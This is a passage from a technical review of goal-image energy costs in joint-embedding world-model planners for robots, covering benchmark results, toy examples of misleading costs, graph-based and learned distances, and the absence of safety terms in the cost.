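These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, and they show that goal-image energy can guide a real arm. But the two systems also differ in their encoders, training data and size, so the separate cost may not explain the difference in their results. The success rates are also imprecise. For example, grasping a box succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 47%.

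In the table, the robot placed the box in 13 of 20 trials but grasped it in only 5 of 20 when grasping was the whole task, even though placing a box requires grasping it first. The gap is probably too large to be luck. It may be partly because the robot received one goal image for grasping and three for placing. The second of those three shows the box near its destination, so the robot could keep trying to match that image even if its first attempt to grip the box had failed.

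The second comparison was with Cosmos, a model from Nvidia that predicts video. Assran and colleagues trained it further on Droid and gave it the same kind of planner, with an energy computed in its own latent space. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. In the laboratory where they compared the two, Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed the cup or the box. V-JEPA 2-AC did so with the cup in 80% of trials and with the box in 50%.

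V-JEPA 2-AC was faster even though it examined ten times as many candidates as Cosmos. It spent about 0.002 seconds on each imagined future, and Cosmos spent about 0.3 seconds. This supports LeCun's case for predicting embeddings when a robot has to plan in real time. It is weaker evidence about which model gives the better cost, because Cosmos had a much smaller search. V-JEPA 2-AC is still slow at 16 seconds per action. A placement takes up to 18 actions, so planning how to move one cup could take nearly five minutes.

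### The energy landscape as a small audit

In one reaching task, the gripper had to move 10 cm sideways to match the goal image. Assran and colleagues computed the energy of many single horizontal movements and published the results as a surface plot. This partly carries out the second test of an auditable objective, which is to find out what scores best under the cost.

The energy is lowest at a sideways movement of about 5 cm, which is in the right direction but only half the correct distance. A robot that looks again after every action can tolerate this error. In three reaching tasks, the arm got closer to its goal with each step and ended less than 4 cm away.

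The plot is weaker evidence than it first seems, though, because its axes are marked only from −5 to 5 cm. The correct movement appears to lie outside the plotted area, and the minimum lies at the edge of the marked range. The planner could not have chosen the correct movement anyway, because each action is limited to less than 10 cm along any single axis.

The energies in the plot range only from about 0.40 to 0.44. Values this small must be averages over the 360,448 numbers, not sums. The planner can still use them because it only has to rank the candidates. But even the best action leaves an energy of about 0.40, so a person who sees 0.41 in a log can't tell whether the robot has nearly reached the goal or barely started. An engineer who wanted the robot to stop once the energy was low enough would have to find the threshold by experiment, perhaps separately for each scene.

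The narrow range also affects how much weight a guardrail cost needs. If the smallest violation has a guardrail cost of 1, the weight only has to exceed the largest difference in task cost between any two plans, which is about 0.04 for the movements in this plot. In another scene the energy might vary five times as much, and the planner would then accept violations that the same weight had ruled out. A separate cost at least lets designers measure this difference, but they would have to do so in every scene where the robot might work.

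The same paper's appendix includes a larger check. For each of several camera positions, the researchers had the arm make 200 random horizontal movements of about 5 cm. They treated the frame after each movement as a goal image, searched for the action with the lowest energy, and compared that action with the arm's actual movement. The average error was about 1.6 cm.

This tests a cost well because it looks for the minimum in many cases where the right answer is known. But the test was limited to an arm holding nothing, goals one step away, and ordinary scenes. Nobody searched for a strange scene whose embedding is close to the goal's, which is the kind of error that worries Byrnes.

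Assran and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn predicted latent states into pictures. When they fed the predictor a series of movements with the gripper closed, the pictures showed a cup moving with the arm, but the cup stayed in place when they repeated the movements with the gripper open. In a longer sequence, the predicted cup ended up slightly too low. The pictures can reveal a predictor's mistakes, but they don't show how much the cup contributes to the energy compared with the arm or the table.

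### What people still had to supply

The energy formula does not specify a task, so people supplied most of the objective in the placement trials by choosing three goal images and a schedule for using them. The first image shows the gripper holding the object, the second shows the object near its destination, and the third shows it in place. The planner minimises the distance to the first image for 4 steps, to the second for the next 10 and to the third for the last 4. It switches images on schedule, whether or not it has matched the current one.

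A toy version shows why the planner needs this help. A gripper moves along a line, one unit per step. It starts at 4 and must bring a box from 0 to 10. It picks up the box automatically on reaching it. The final image shows both at 10, and the cost is the sum of the gripper's and the box's distances from their positions in that image.

| Target image | Cost now | After a step left, toward the box | After a step right |
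|---|---|---|---|
| Final: gripper at 10, box at 10 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| First sub-goal: gripper at 0, box at 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

With only the final image, a planner that looks one step ahead moves right, away from the box. It stops at position 10 with a cost of 10, because any single step would raise the cost. Pixel distance failed in the same way, but here the encoder, the predictor and the distance are all perfect. The planner would have to look at least ten steps ahead to find that fetching the box lowers the cost.

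The sub-goal solves the problem because a step toward the box now lowers the cost immediately. The gripper reaches the box in four steps, and the planner can then switch to the final image and carry the box to 10 in ten more. But the switch must not come before the gripper reaches the box. If the gripper had started at 6, it would only be at 2 after four steps. The target would then change, a step to the right would lower the cost again, and the gripper would leave without the box.

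People did the work that the 2022 design assigns to the configurator. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) compares the use of sub-goal images to how people learn by watching others. That seems right, and it means the robot was following a very short demonstration. The announcement also lists prediction at a single time scale as a limitation, since tasks such as loading a dishwasher would need several time scales.

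Goal images are also inconvenient, because someone usually has to arrange the scene and photograph it before asking the robot to produce it. Assran and colleagues accept that giving a robot goals in language may be more natural.

The researchers also chose the camera position by hand, trying several and keeping one that worked well in all their experiments. The position mattered because the predictor receives movements as coordinates relative to the robot's base, which is often out of view, so it has to infer the direction of the axes from the image. The inferred axes were rotated by an angle that grew almost in proportion to the camera's position around the table. Moving the camera could therefore make the same formula send the arm in a different direction. The researchers point out that a robot could correct the error by making random movements and measuring the rotation, but they did not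 do this.

The camera position and the timetable can each determine whether the robot picks up the box. Neither appears in the energy function, so an auditor who read only the formula would miss both.

### No intrinsic cost and no critic

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025), a survey, presents LeCun's architecture as the template for this kind of planning and illustrates it with a planner that minimizes the L1 distance to a goal embedding. Such a planner reduces LeCun's cost module to a single subgoal term. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, has no hard-wired cost for force, heat or closeness to people, and no trained component that predicts future costs.

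Without an intrinsic cost, damage counts against a plan only if it makes the scene look less like the goal image. Suppose a glass stands in the arm's way and also appears, upright, in the goal image. A movement predicted to knock it over gets a higher energy, but this increase may be smaller than the reduction from bringing the gripper closer to its target. Once the glass has broken, every plan includes about the same extra distance from the goal, so the broken glass hardly affects which plan the robot chooses. If the glass is missing from the goal image, removing it by any means lowers the energy.

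Without a critic, nothing estimates what will happen after the plan ends, which is a serious gap for a planner that looks one action ahead. In the toy example, a critic that accurately predicted the number of steps from each position to success would have given the step toward the box a lower cost, with no need for a sub-goal image. TD-MPC uses its learned value to estimate what happens beyond the end of its plan. The images and the timetable thus made up for the missing critic as well as the missing configurator.

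V-JEPA 2-AC is easier to audit because it has no critic. Its planner has no learned forecast that could be wildly wrong, like TD-MPC2's values on the humanoid, and no policy network that could choose actions without using the cost. If somebody replaces the goal image, the planner moves the arm toward the new goal without retraining. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore does well on the third test, whether changing the cost alone changes the actions. It does worse on the first, since nobody can say in ordinary terms what an average difference over 360,448 learned numbers measures.

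According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), people wrote the cost by hand, after training, in every joint-embedding world model deployed up to November 2026. They wrote only a distance formula, not an intrinsic cost like LeCun's.

### The December 2025 study of design choices

By late 2025 there were several such planners, and they differed in so many ways that it was unclear which differences mattered. To find out, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, started from DINO-WM and changed one component at a time: the encoder, the predictor's design and size, the training losses, the search method and the distance. Most of their tests were in simulation, including mazes, Push-T and a kitchen. They also used 16 videos of a real Franka arm, comparing the planner's actions with the recorded ones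 instead of running them on the robot.

#### Encoder

Planners with DINO encoders clearly did better than planners with V-JEPA or V-JEPA 2 encoders. The comparison was fairly even because the encoders were the same size and used the same number of patches per frame. The researchers suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so when an object moves, only a few patches change and the change is easier to predict. V-JEPA spreads information about an object over many overlapping patches. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the earlier finding that DINO-WM does much worse when one vector has to represent the whole image. The newer DINOv3 helped only with realistic images.

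A larger encoder improved results on real-world video but not in the simple simulations. Terver and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that a larger embedding space makes it harder for the planner to distinguish nearby states.

#### Planner

The cross-entropy method gave the best results overall. Gradient-based planning, which LeCun had preferred, worked very well on a set of simulated reaching tasks, where moving straight toward the goal nearly always helps. It performed very poorly in mazes, in the two-room world and on Push-T. An agent may first have to move away from its goal to get around a wall, and a method that only follows the slope of the energy gets stuck. Zhou and colleagues had also found that gradient descent did worse on Push-T, where it succeeded in 28% of attempts and the cross-entropy method in 86%, both without replanning.

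The published energy landscape of V-JEPA 2-AC comes from a reaching task, and on its own it gives too simple a picture of the cost. Assran and colleagues described the landscape as relatively smooth and locally convex (shaped like a bowl), which they expected to make planning easier. But on real-world video of an arm handling objects, gradient methods did significantly worse than sampling. Terver and colleagues attribute this to an energy with several separate low regions.

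#### Distance

L2 distance, which squares each difference before adding them up, beat L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences, in every setup. The two can rank outcomes differently. Suppose a latent state has three numbers, and one predicted outcome differs from the goal by 3 in only one of them, while another differs by 1.2 in all three. The first outcome is closer to the goal under L1 (3 versus 3.6), but the second is closer under L2 because its squared differences add up to 4.32 rather than 9.

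| | Differences | L1 distance | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Outcome B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.32 |

An L1 planner chooses A, which has one large mismatch, and an L2 planner chooses B, which has several small ones, because squaring gives large mismatches more weight. B is the better choice if the large mismatch is a cup on the floor, but A may be better if the small ones come from a change in the light. People who choose a distance formula make this kind of judgement, usually without knowing what the numbers represent in the scene.

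The result may not generalise, because Terver and colleagues trained their predictors to minimise squared error, which could favour a planner that also uses squared differences.

#### A second term in the cost

Planners did better with proprioception, meaning the robot's own measurements of its position. In simulated reaching tasks without it, the arm came close to the goal and then swung back and forth around it. Terver and colleagues explain that small movements near the goal hardly change the visual embedding. Their cost for most simulated tasks therefore had two terms:

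L = L_vis + 0.1 · L_prop.

L_vis is the distance between the visual embeddings, and L_prop is the distance between the embeddings of the robot's measured position and the position at the goal. L_prop is much easier to interpret than L_vis. It also shows how a cost function can grow, since an energy that was meant to need only an image now has two terms and a hand-chosen weight.

#### The combined system

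Terver and colleagues combined the best choices and compared the resulting model with DINO-WM and with V-JEPA 2-AC, which they retrained after fixing a bug in its rollout loss. The kitchen figures are success rates in percent, and the real-arm figures are scores for how closely the planned actions match the recorded ones.

| System | Push-T | Kitchen, reach | Kitchen, place | Real-arm video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
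| DINO-WM | 66.0 | 19.1 | 21.7 | 39.4 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, retrained | not given | 16.2 | 33.1 | 42.9 |
| Combined system | 70.2 | 25.4 | 30.7 | 48.2 |

The combined system beat DINO-WM on every task, but several of the gains are smaller than the variation between training runs and evaluations, and V-JEPA 2-AC was still slightly ahead at placing objects in the kitchen. The kitchen is a hard test because the predictors had learned only from real video. DINO-WM's result on Push-T is also far below the 90% reported in its own paper. Terver and colleagues averaged success over the last ten rounds of training and used more test episodes, which probably explains part of the gap. Success rates for these planners are therefore hard to compare across papers.

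Terver and colleagues report that a model can accurately predict the results of a long series of actions and still fail at the task. The failure must then come from the search or the cost. A better search would prevent some of these failures, but not those in which the lowest-energy plan is wrong.

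## 2026: what distance to a goal embedding measures

To find plans that have the lowest energy but fail the task, researchers have to compute a model's energy for thousands of situations, and often retrain the model to see what changes. This began to take much less compute in March 2026, when Maes and colleagues published LeWorldModel. It has about 15 million parameters, compared with more than a billion in V-JEPA 2-AC. A single GPU can train it in a few hours, and it plans in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as DINO-WM. Many of the year's studies of goal-image energies used it.

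### LeWorldModel

The training loss is the prediction error plus SIGReg, the regulariser against collapse, applied to a batch of embeddings Z:

L = ‖ẑ₂ − z₂‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

Maes and colleagues set λ, the only weight that needs tuning, to 0.1. PLDM, an earlier model that also learns its encoder from scratch, has six such weights.

As with V-JEPA 2-AC, nothing in this loss trains the distance to the goal that the planner later uses as its cost.

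Maes and colleagues tested the model on four simulated tasks: Push-T; Cube, where a robot arm carries a cube to a target; Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to match a pose; and TwoRoom, where a dot moves through a doorway to a place in another room. Each goal image came from 25 steps after the starting position in the same recording, so the goals were always reachable and fairly close. On most tasks, the planner had 50 steps to reach the goal.

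LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of attempts on Push-T, 87% on TwoRoom, 86% on Reacher and 74% on Cube. It beat both PLDM and DINO-WM on Push-T and Reacher, but both beat it on TwoRoom, which looks like the easiest of the four tasks because only a dot's position changes. Maes and colleagues suggested that SIGReg has difficulty spreading such simple data over 192 dimensions. But the embedding did contain the dot's position. A linear probe, a simple regression that estimates a physical quantity from the embedding, gave estimates that had a correlation of 0.996 with the true position, as high as for PLDM. They concluded that the problem was elsewhere, perhaps in the predictor or the planning procedure.

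### Straight lines through walls

A toy version of TwoRoom shows how a cost can fail even if it receives the exact position. In this version, a wall runs along x = 5, its only door is at (5, 0), and the goal is at (6, 8).

| Position | Straight-line distance to the goal | Distance through the door |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 8) | 2.0 | 16.1 |
| (4, 0) | 8.2 | 9.1 |

A planner that minimises straight-line distance selects (4, 8), where the agent stands against the wall on the wrong side. From there, the agent would have to travel about 14 units along the shortest route before the cost fell below 2. If the planning horizon is shorter than that, every plan that leaves (4, 8) seems to raise the cost.

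Two embeddings can also be close even if the agent has to pass through many intermediate situations to get from one to the other. The embeddings of real images fill only a small part of the 192-dimensional space, and that part may be curved, like a mountain road with two bends that are fifty metres apart in a straight line but a kilometre apart by road.

The clearest evidence that this happens comes from Zunzhi You, Linwei Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*. They placed the dot at each of 1,882 positions in TwoRoom, encoded the images, and computed the cost as the squared distance to the goal's embedding. The cost was low around the goal, but also in other areas far away. In three failed attempts that they mapped, the dot got stuck at positions with costs in the lowest 3%, 5% and 30%, although it still had 83 to 109 pixels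 to travel.

For one goal, they compared the cost with the length of the shortest path from every position. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the cost put positions in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. Over the whole map, the correlation was −0.17. An attempt counts as a success once the dot is within 16 pixels of the goal, so in this case the cost became reliable only after the agent had succeeded.

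This is the second test of an auditable objective, which is to find out what the cost ranks best. The researchers could check this almost exhaustively because a dot's position takes only two numbers. A robot arm and several objects have too many possible arrangements to list.

### Distance along a graph

You and colleagues also found that the embeddings preserve the layout of the rooms. Methods that draw a map by keeping each embedding near its closest neighbours recovered the two rooms, whereas methods that rely on all the straight-line distances folded the map onto itself. They therefore replaced the cost with one built from short distances, which seem to be reliable:

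1. Encode 5,000 images from the training recordings.
2. Connect two images if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours, and make the length of the connection the straight-line distance between their embeddings.
3. Compute the shortest path through these connections between every pair of images.
4. During planning, attach the predicted outcome q and the goal g to the four nearest images each, and take the shortest total route.

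In symbols, the cost is

C(q, g) = min [‖q − v_i‖ + D_ij + ‖v_j − g‖],

where v_i and v_j are images near q and g, and D_ij is the shortest path between them. If q and g are already close neighbours, the cost is simply the straight-line distance. The encoder, predictor and search stay the same, and one search takes at most 7% longer.

The table gives success rates for the nearest and farthest goals, each from 300 pairs of start and goal.

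| Task | Steps to the goal in the recording | Straight-line cost | Graph cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 25 | 91.4% | 99.8% |
| TwoRoom | 75 | 27.3% | 94.6% |
| Reacher | 25 | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Reacher | 100 | 80.6% | 100% |
| Cube | 25 | 47.6% | 57.9% |
| Cube | 100 | 34.8% | 50.6% |
| Push-T | 25 | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Push-T | 100 | 12.8% | 27.9% |

The usual test, with goals 25 steps away, hides most of the problem.

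Several checks support the claim that the straight-line cost caused the failures. When You and colleagues quadrupled the number of candidate plans, the success rate with that cost rose by at most 3.2 percentage points at the farthest goals. When they kept the graph's images but measured straight lines between them, most of the graph cost's gain disappeared. They also replaced the learned predictor with the simulator itself, which made every prediction exact. Planning with the graph cost then succeeded in all 100 attempts at the farthest TwoRoom goals. Planning with the straight-line cost succeeded in 19% of attempts, slightly fewer than the 24% with the learned predictor.

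Exact predictions probably worsened performance because the agent often stopped beside the doorway, where moving towards the goal initially raises the true cost. You et al. suggest that errors in the learned predictor had made the estimated cost of some of those moves too low. If so, the planner's success depended partly on one error cancelling another, and improving the predictor would have reduced performance for no obvious reason.

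Other models have the same problem as LeWorldModel. *LiND-JEPA* (2026) reports that latent distance also stops growing with physical distance in DINO-WM and SD-JEPA. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) shows that in two maze tasks the cost can favour a position across a wall from the goal because the two look similar. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports that on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks, planning fails when reaching the target takes more steps than each plan covers, even if a simulator makes the predictions. The graph results suggest that this limit comes at least partly from the cost, because in TwoRoom the agent usually reached goals 75 steps away even though each plan still covered only 25 steps.

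Planning can also fail because the graph is wrong. For one of the trained models, You and colleagues built a graph in which two connections ran through the wall. The planner succeeded in only 16% of attempts whose shortest path used those connections, and in 96% of the others. Graphs with fewer images or more neighbours per image often had more connections through the wall.

Such errors are easier to find than a falsely low value in a formula over 192 numbers. An auditor could look at the images at either end of a connection and judge whether the robot can get directly from one to the other, though there could be up to 37,500 connections to check.

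The graph cost helped much less on Cube and Push-T. You et al. think this is because of contact: a gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, but only the second can lift it. The graph's connections also work equally in both directions, although pushing a block into a corner is much easier than getting it out. Because every goal came from the training recordings, the results don't show how well the graph would work in unfamiliar scenes.

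### A hyperbolic distance

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoWorld*, replaced the straight line too, but they chose the new geometry in advance. They place V-JEPA 2's embeddings inside a ball and measure the hyperbolic distance between them:

d(x, y) = (1/√c) · arcosh(1 + 2c‖x − y‖² / ((1 − c‖x‖²)(1 − c‖y‖²))).

The learned constant c sets how strongly the space curves. Distances stretch towards the edge of the ball, and the increasing room there suits structures that branch like a tree, such as a procedure with steps and substeps.

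Changing the distance formula can change the plan. Suppose c is 1, the goal lies 0.80 from the centre, and two predicted outcomes lie on the same line at 0.70 and 0.89. Their straight-line distances to the goal are 0.10 and 0.09, so the planner would choose the second outcome. Their hyperbolic distances are 0.46 and 0.65, so it would choose the first.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on instructional videos instead of robots. The system is given the start and the goal and has to name the actions in between. It succeeds only if every action is correct and in the right order. When the start and goal were images, the largest models had these success rates on two video collections.

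| Collection | Actions to name | V-JEPA 2 | GeoWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossTask | 3 | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| CrossTask | 4 | 31.4% | 31.5% |
| COIN | 3 | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| COIN | 4 | 23.4% | 27.8% |

When video clips replaced images, GeoWorld got six actions right in 18.3% of cases, compared with 16.9% for V-JEPA 2. The gains are consistent but mostly small, and the smallest could easily be due to chance.

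It is also unclear where they come from. Zhang and colleagues add a second training stage that penalizes predicted paths that break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Hyperbolic distance obeys this rule for any three points, so the penalty as written is always zero.

The encoder stays frozen, and the mapping into the ball changes the length of each embedding but not its direction, so a feature that V-JEPA 2 barely represents would probably still have little effect on the distance. The formula also contains no information about where the doors are, whereas the graph gets that from recordings of agents using them.

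### Features that barely count

A cost can also fail by giving the wrong features most of the weight. Suppose a robot has to turn an object to match a goal image. At the start, the mismatch in the arm's position contributes 99 units to the squared distance, and the mismatch in the object's angle contributes 1.

| Outcome | Arm | Angle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Angle corrected, arm unchanged | 99 | 0 | 99 |
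| Arm slightly closer, angle unchanged | 97 | 1 | 98 |

The planner moves the arm slightly closer rather than turning the object all the way. Once the arm is in place, only the angle contributes to the cost. But to turn the object, the arm would have to move away again, which would probably add more than 1 to the cost.

A probe could still recover the angle perfectly because it can multiply a weak signal by any factor, whereas the planner's distance formula applies no such scaling.

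In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) define a direction's metric leverage as its average contribution to squared distance, and show that it equals twice the variance along that direction. They also prove that a linear probe can recover the state exactly even when the correlation between latent distance and state distance is arbitrarily close to zero. If the arm and the angle in the example follow independent normal distributions, with average contributions of 99 and 1, the correlation between the total squared distance and the angle's contribution is about 0.01.

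In LeWorldModel, a linear probe explained roughly 87 to 90% of the variation in the Push-T block's angle. Yet when Hu and colleagues compared pairs of images, the rank correlation between latent distance and distance in task state was only 0.13 on Push-T and zero on Cube.

SIGReg, the regulariser that prevents collapse, may be part of the reason. It pushes all 192 directions of the embedding towards the same spread. If it fully succeeded, and six directions encoded the six numbers that describe the state in Push-T, those directions would contribute only 6/192 of the average squared distance, or about 3%, and the rest of the cost would come from the other 186 directions.

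#### Training the distance to follow the state

Hu and colleagues' remedy, called SCALE, adds a third term to LeWorldModel's loss. At each training step, it takes 4,096 pairs of images and computes two squared distances for each pair: x between the embeddings, and y between the task states recorded by the simulator. After rescaling both lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it adds the penalty

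L_corr = 1 − average of (x · y).

The penalty is zero when the two lists are perfectly correlated. After training, the planner works from images alone and uses the same squared distance as before.

The table compares SCALE with a control model that learned from the same state labels through a small extra network, which predicts the state from the embedding. Training the control this way makes the state easy to read from the embedding but does not force the state to affect distance. Each cell gives the rank correlation, followed by the success rate averaged over five search sizes. All the goals were 25 steps away.

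| Task | LeWorldModel | SCALE | Control | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13; 63.9% | 0.77; 68.3% | 0.18; 69.1% | 0.70; 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18; 78.8% | 0.53; 81.4% | 0.17; 80.0% | 0.46; 73.3% |
| Cube | 0.00; 64.3% | 0.56; 70.8% | 0.03; 68.4% | 0.46; 62.5% |
| TwoRoom | 0.41; 82.5% | 0.77; 92.7% | 0.41; 83.3% | 0.85; 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52; 80.9% | 0.80; 83.4% | 0.52; 78.7% | 0.50; 90.4% |

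SCALE beat LeWorldModel on every task, and on TwoRoom the comparison with the control strongly suggests that the distance caused the improvement. On Push-T, however, the control did slightly better than SCALE even though the control's correlation hardly rose, and DINO-WM had a correlation of 0.70 but the lowest success rate. The correlation over random pairs of images therefore poorly predicts which model will plan well. A planner compares the outcomes of plans that start from the same place, and many random pairs are much farther apart than those outcomes.

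Hu and colleagues also prove a guarantee, though a weak one. Suppose predictions are exact, the planner considers M plans, and ρ is the correlation between latent and state distance to the goal across those plans. The chosen plan's squared state distance then exceeds the best available one by at most

2s√(M(1 − ρ)),

where s is the standard deviation of the plans' squared state distances. With ρ = 0.99, this comes to about 3.5 standard deviations for 300 plans and 19 for 9,000. These are worst cases, but the guarantee gets weaker as the search gets larger, which fits Byrnes's argument that a stronger search is more likely to find the errors in a cost.

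### Losses taken from the success criterion

Hara and Suzuki also used labels in training, but took their list of quantities from the benchmark's definition of success. Their loss adds a linear readout W for each quantity p in that definition and penalises its errors on both the encoder's output and the predictor's:

‖Wz − p‖² + ‖Wẑ − p‖².

The same readout has to work for both predicted and encoded embeddings because the planner compares one with the other. The readout is discarded after training, and the planning cost is unchanged.

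In the cube-stacking task, training on the hand's position reduced the readout error from 3.2 cm to 0.14 cm, far below the 2 cm tolerance. But a better readout did not guarantee better planning. The table shows the task's baseline success rates and their changes in percentage points, depending on which quantities the loss included.

| Quantities in the loss | All trials | Only the hand has to move | The cube has to move too |
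|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 30.1% | 44.8% | 16.1% |
| Hand | −1.3 | +5.9 | −8.2 |
| Cube | −0.4 | −7.9 | +6.8 |
| Both | +5.1 | +9.1 | +1.2 |

When the loss included only one quantity, the planner got better at trials that tested that quantity and worse at the others, so the overall success rate didn't show either change. The model trained on the cube alone encoded the hand's position more accurately than the baseline, but did worse when only the hand had to move. Hara and Suzuki can't yet explain this. The cube's position may have gained so much weight in the distance that the hand's position counted for relatively less, as in the example with the arm and the angle.

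They recommend training on every quantity in the success criterion. This raised success by 3.5 points on Push-T and 3.4 on Cube. In a task with a coffee machine, it made no significant difference, while training on the coffee pod's position alone gained 3.9 points. Most of these results come from a single training run each. In the stacking task, five models trained on both quantities with different weights and random seeds gained between 1.35 and 11.35 points, so the exact sizes of the gains are unreliable.

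### What a goal image leaves open

These remedies are necessary partly because a goal image doesn't indicate which of its features matter. *RT-Sketch* (2024), which trains robots to follow hand-drawn sketches, describes goal images as overspecified. *Rearrangement* (2020) points out that they can also be underspecified, because an object may be out of view and a photograph may not show that one thing is inside another. A picture of a closed drawer looks the same whether or not a spoon is in it.

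Designers can replace the goal image with a goal that specifies only what they want. Such a goal is easier to state, but a trained network has to fill in the rest. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) reports a planner that receives a target position for the cube but none for the arm. The planner still compares whole embeddings, so a network supplies the missing parts of the goal, including a position for the arm. Success fell by up to 10 points when that network had no information about the current situation. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) takes the goal from a written instruction and also uses a trained network to turn it into a target embedding.

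Even when an ordinary photograph specifies the goal, the encoder determines what the planner pursues. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) made LeWorldModel's planner pursue a different outcome by changing a goal image too slightly for a person to notice.

#### Labels as a specification

When a remedy uses task-state labels, whoever chooses the labels also chooses part of the objective. For Push-T, Hu and colleagues chose two numbers for the disc's position, two for the block's position and two for the block's angle. They rescaled all six to the same spread, so the disc's position, the block's position and the block's angle each make up about a third of the distance that SCALE is meant to match. Someone who only wants the block moved would give the disc no weight. On Cube, the success criterion depends only on the cube's position, but six of the nine numbers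 they chose describe the gripper.

They checked whether their choice of quantities mattered by using the simulator's full state instead, and seven of eight success rates changed by at most 1.2 points. This is reassuring for these benchmarks, but the full state still includes all the chosen quantities, so the test doesn't show what would happen if designers left out something important.

Hara and Suzuki write that the success criterion, not the designer, determines what to label, but someone has to write that criterion, and they wrote it themselves for two of their tasks. They required the hand to end within 2 cm of its position in the goal image because, with a tolerance of 4 cm, many trials counted as successes before the robot had moved. The stricter tolerance is a sensible way to make a benchmark harder, but it has little to do with what a person wants from a robot that stacks cubes, since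 that person probably doesn't care where the hand ends up.

Such choices are also hard to see afterwards, because the planner minimises the same formula, ‖ẑ − z_goal‖², before and after training with SCALE, and the designer's priorities are in the encoder's weights. An auditor would need the list of labels and how they were scaled. Designers who have the labels could instead put the readout into the cost and penalise centimetres and degrees directly, with weights that anyone can read. Hara and Suzuki deliberately discard their readout, which makes the objective harder to audit but lets the planner work from a goal image alone and respond to everything in the embedding.

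The graph cost needs no labels because its distances come from the training images. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) also changes only the cost, measuring distance just along directions that reflect task-relevant dynamics. In any such method, the recordings and the rule for selecting directions determine what counts as relevant.

#### What must not happen on the way

All of these changes concern where a plan ends, so the cost still ignores harm done along the way. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, separates this kind of failure from inaccurate prediction, because improving the world model doesn't add a missing safety objective. Summing the distance to the goal over every predicted step doesn't add one either, since it mainly rewards plans that get close to the goal sooner.

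A planner with a graph cost uses the graph's shortest paths only to score the final predicted state, so a plan that drives a robot across a flower bed and ends on the far side gets no penalty for damaging the flowers. This is true even if the shortest paths themselves go around the bed. People tend to avoid doing harm while they collect data, and if nobody ever drove a robot across the bed, the graph contains no images from inside it.

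## 2026: learned costs in place of a fixed distance

The critic in LeCun's 2022 design is trained against a fixed target, the hard-wired intrinsic cost. In 2026 several groups trained the cost of a latent planner, or replaced the distance to a goal image with a score from a larger network. They had no intrinsic cost to train against, so they used other targets. To find out what such a planner is optimizing for, an auditor has to examine the training target as well as the network.

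### A distance that counts steps

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, came closest to the 2022 critic in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*. Their planner still minimises the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's, but they train the encoder so that this distance approximates how many steps the agent needs to reach the goal. This builds the step estimate into the latent space, rather than using a separate network as Tian and colleagues did in 2020.

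The target is a one-line rule under which every step short of the goal costs 1. Take a state s_t, the state s_{t+1} that followed it in a recording, and a goal g. Training moves the distance d towards

d(s_t, g) = 1 + γ · d(s_{t+1}, g),

where γ is a discount slightly below 1.

The recordings show random movement, so an ordinary average would measure how long a wandering agent takes. The loss therefore gives more weight to continuations whose cost is below the current estimate. Suppose two recordings pass through the same state, with remaining costs of 3 and 11, which average 7. If the lower-cost continuation counts nine times as much, the estimate settles at 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 11 = 3.8, which is closer to what a competent agent would need.

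That makes sense only if the difference came from the agent's choices. If it came from luck, such as a door that is open half the time, the expected cost is 7, and the estimate of 3.8 is far too low. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased in random environments.

They tested it in a room divided by a wall with a door, and in mazes whose layouts were not in the training data.

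| Cost | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in an ordinary JEPA | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Trained distance | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Trained distance that can depend on direction | 71% | 96% | 63% |

The 16-point gain in the first column comes from 200 attempts and is unlikely to be due to chance. The 9-point gain in the maze comes from only 80 attempts, so it could be due to chance.

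The trained distance is less reliable far from the goal, partly because discounting flattens it. With γ = 0.9, the cost is 1.9 two steps from the goal and 2.71 at three, but 9.85 at forty and 9.87 at forty-one. A small error in the network can reverse the order of the last two.

This cost does better than a raw distance on the first test of an auditable objective, which is whether people can say what it measures. A value of 2.71 means that the goal should be three steps away, and an engineer can check that by counting. The results only partly answer the second test, because the success rates show that the cost misleads the planner in some mazes but not which positions it wrongly favours. The experiment provides little evidence on the third test, which is whether changing the cost alone changes the actions, because the new encoder came with a new predictor. The estimate also lacks the advantage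 Byrnes saw in LeCun's critic, which was a separate part that researchers could replace.

### Learning an order from the planner's own trips

*Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* isolates the cost much better, because Mylonas and Spyropoulos froze the encoder and the world model and trained only a small network that the planner uses to compare a predicted outcome with the goal.

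Their encoder, I-JEPA, divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 1,280 numbers. The raw cost is the average squared difference over all of them:

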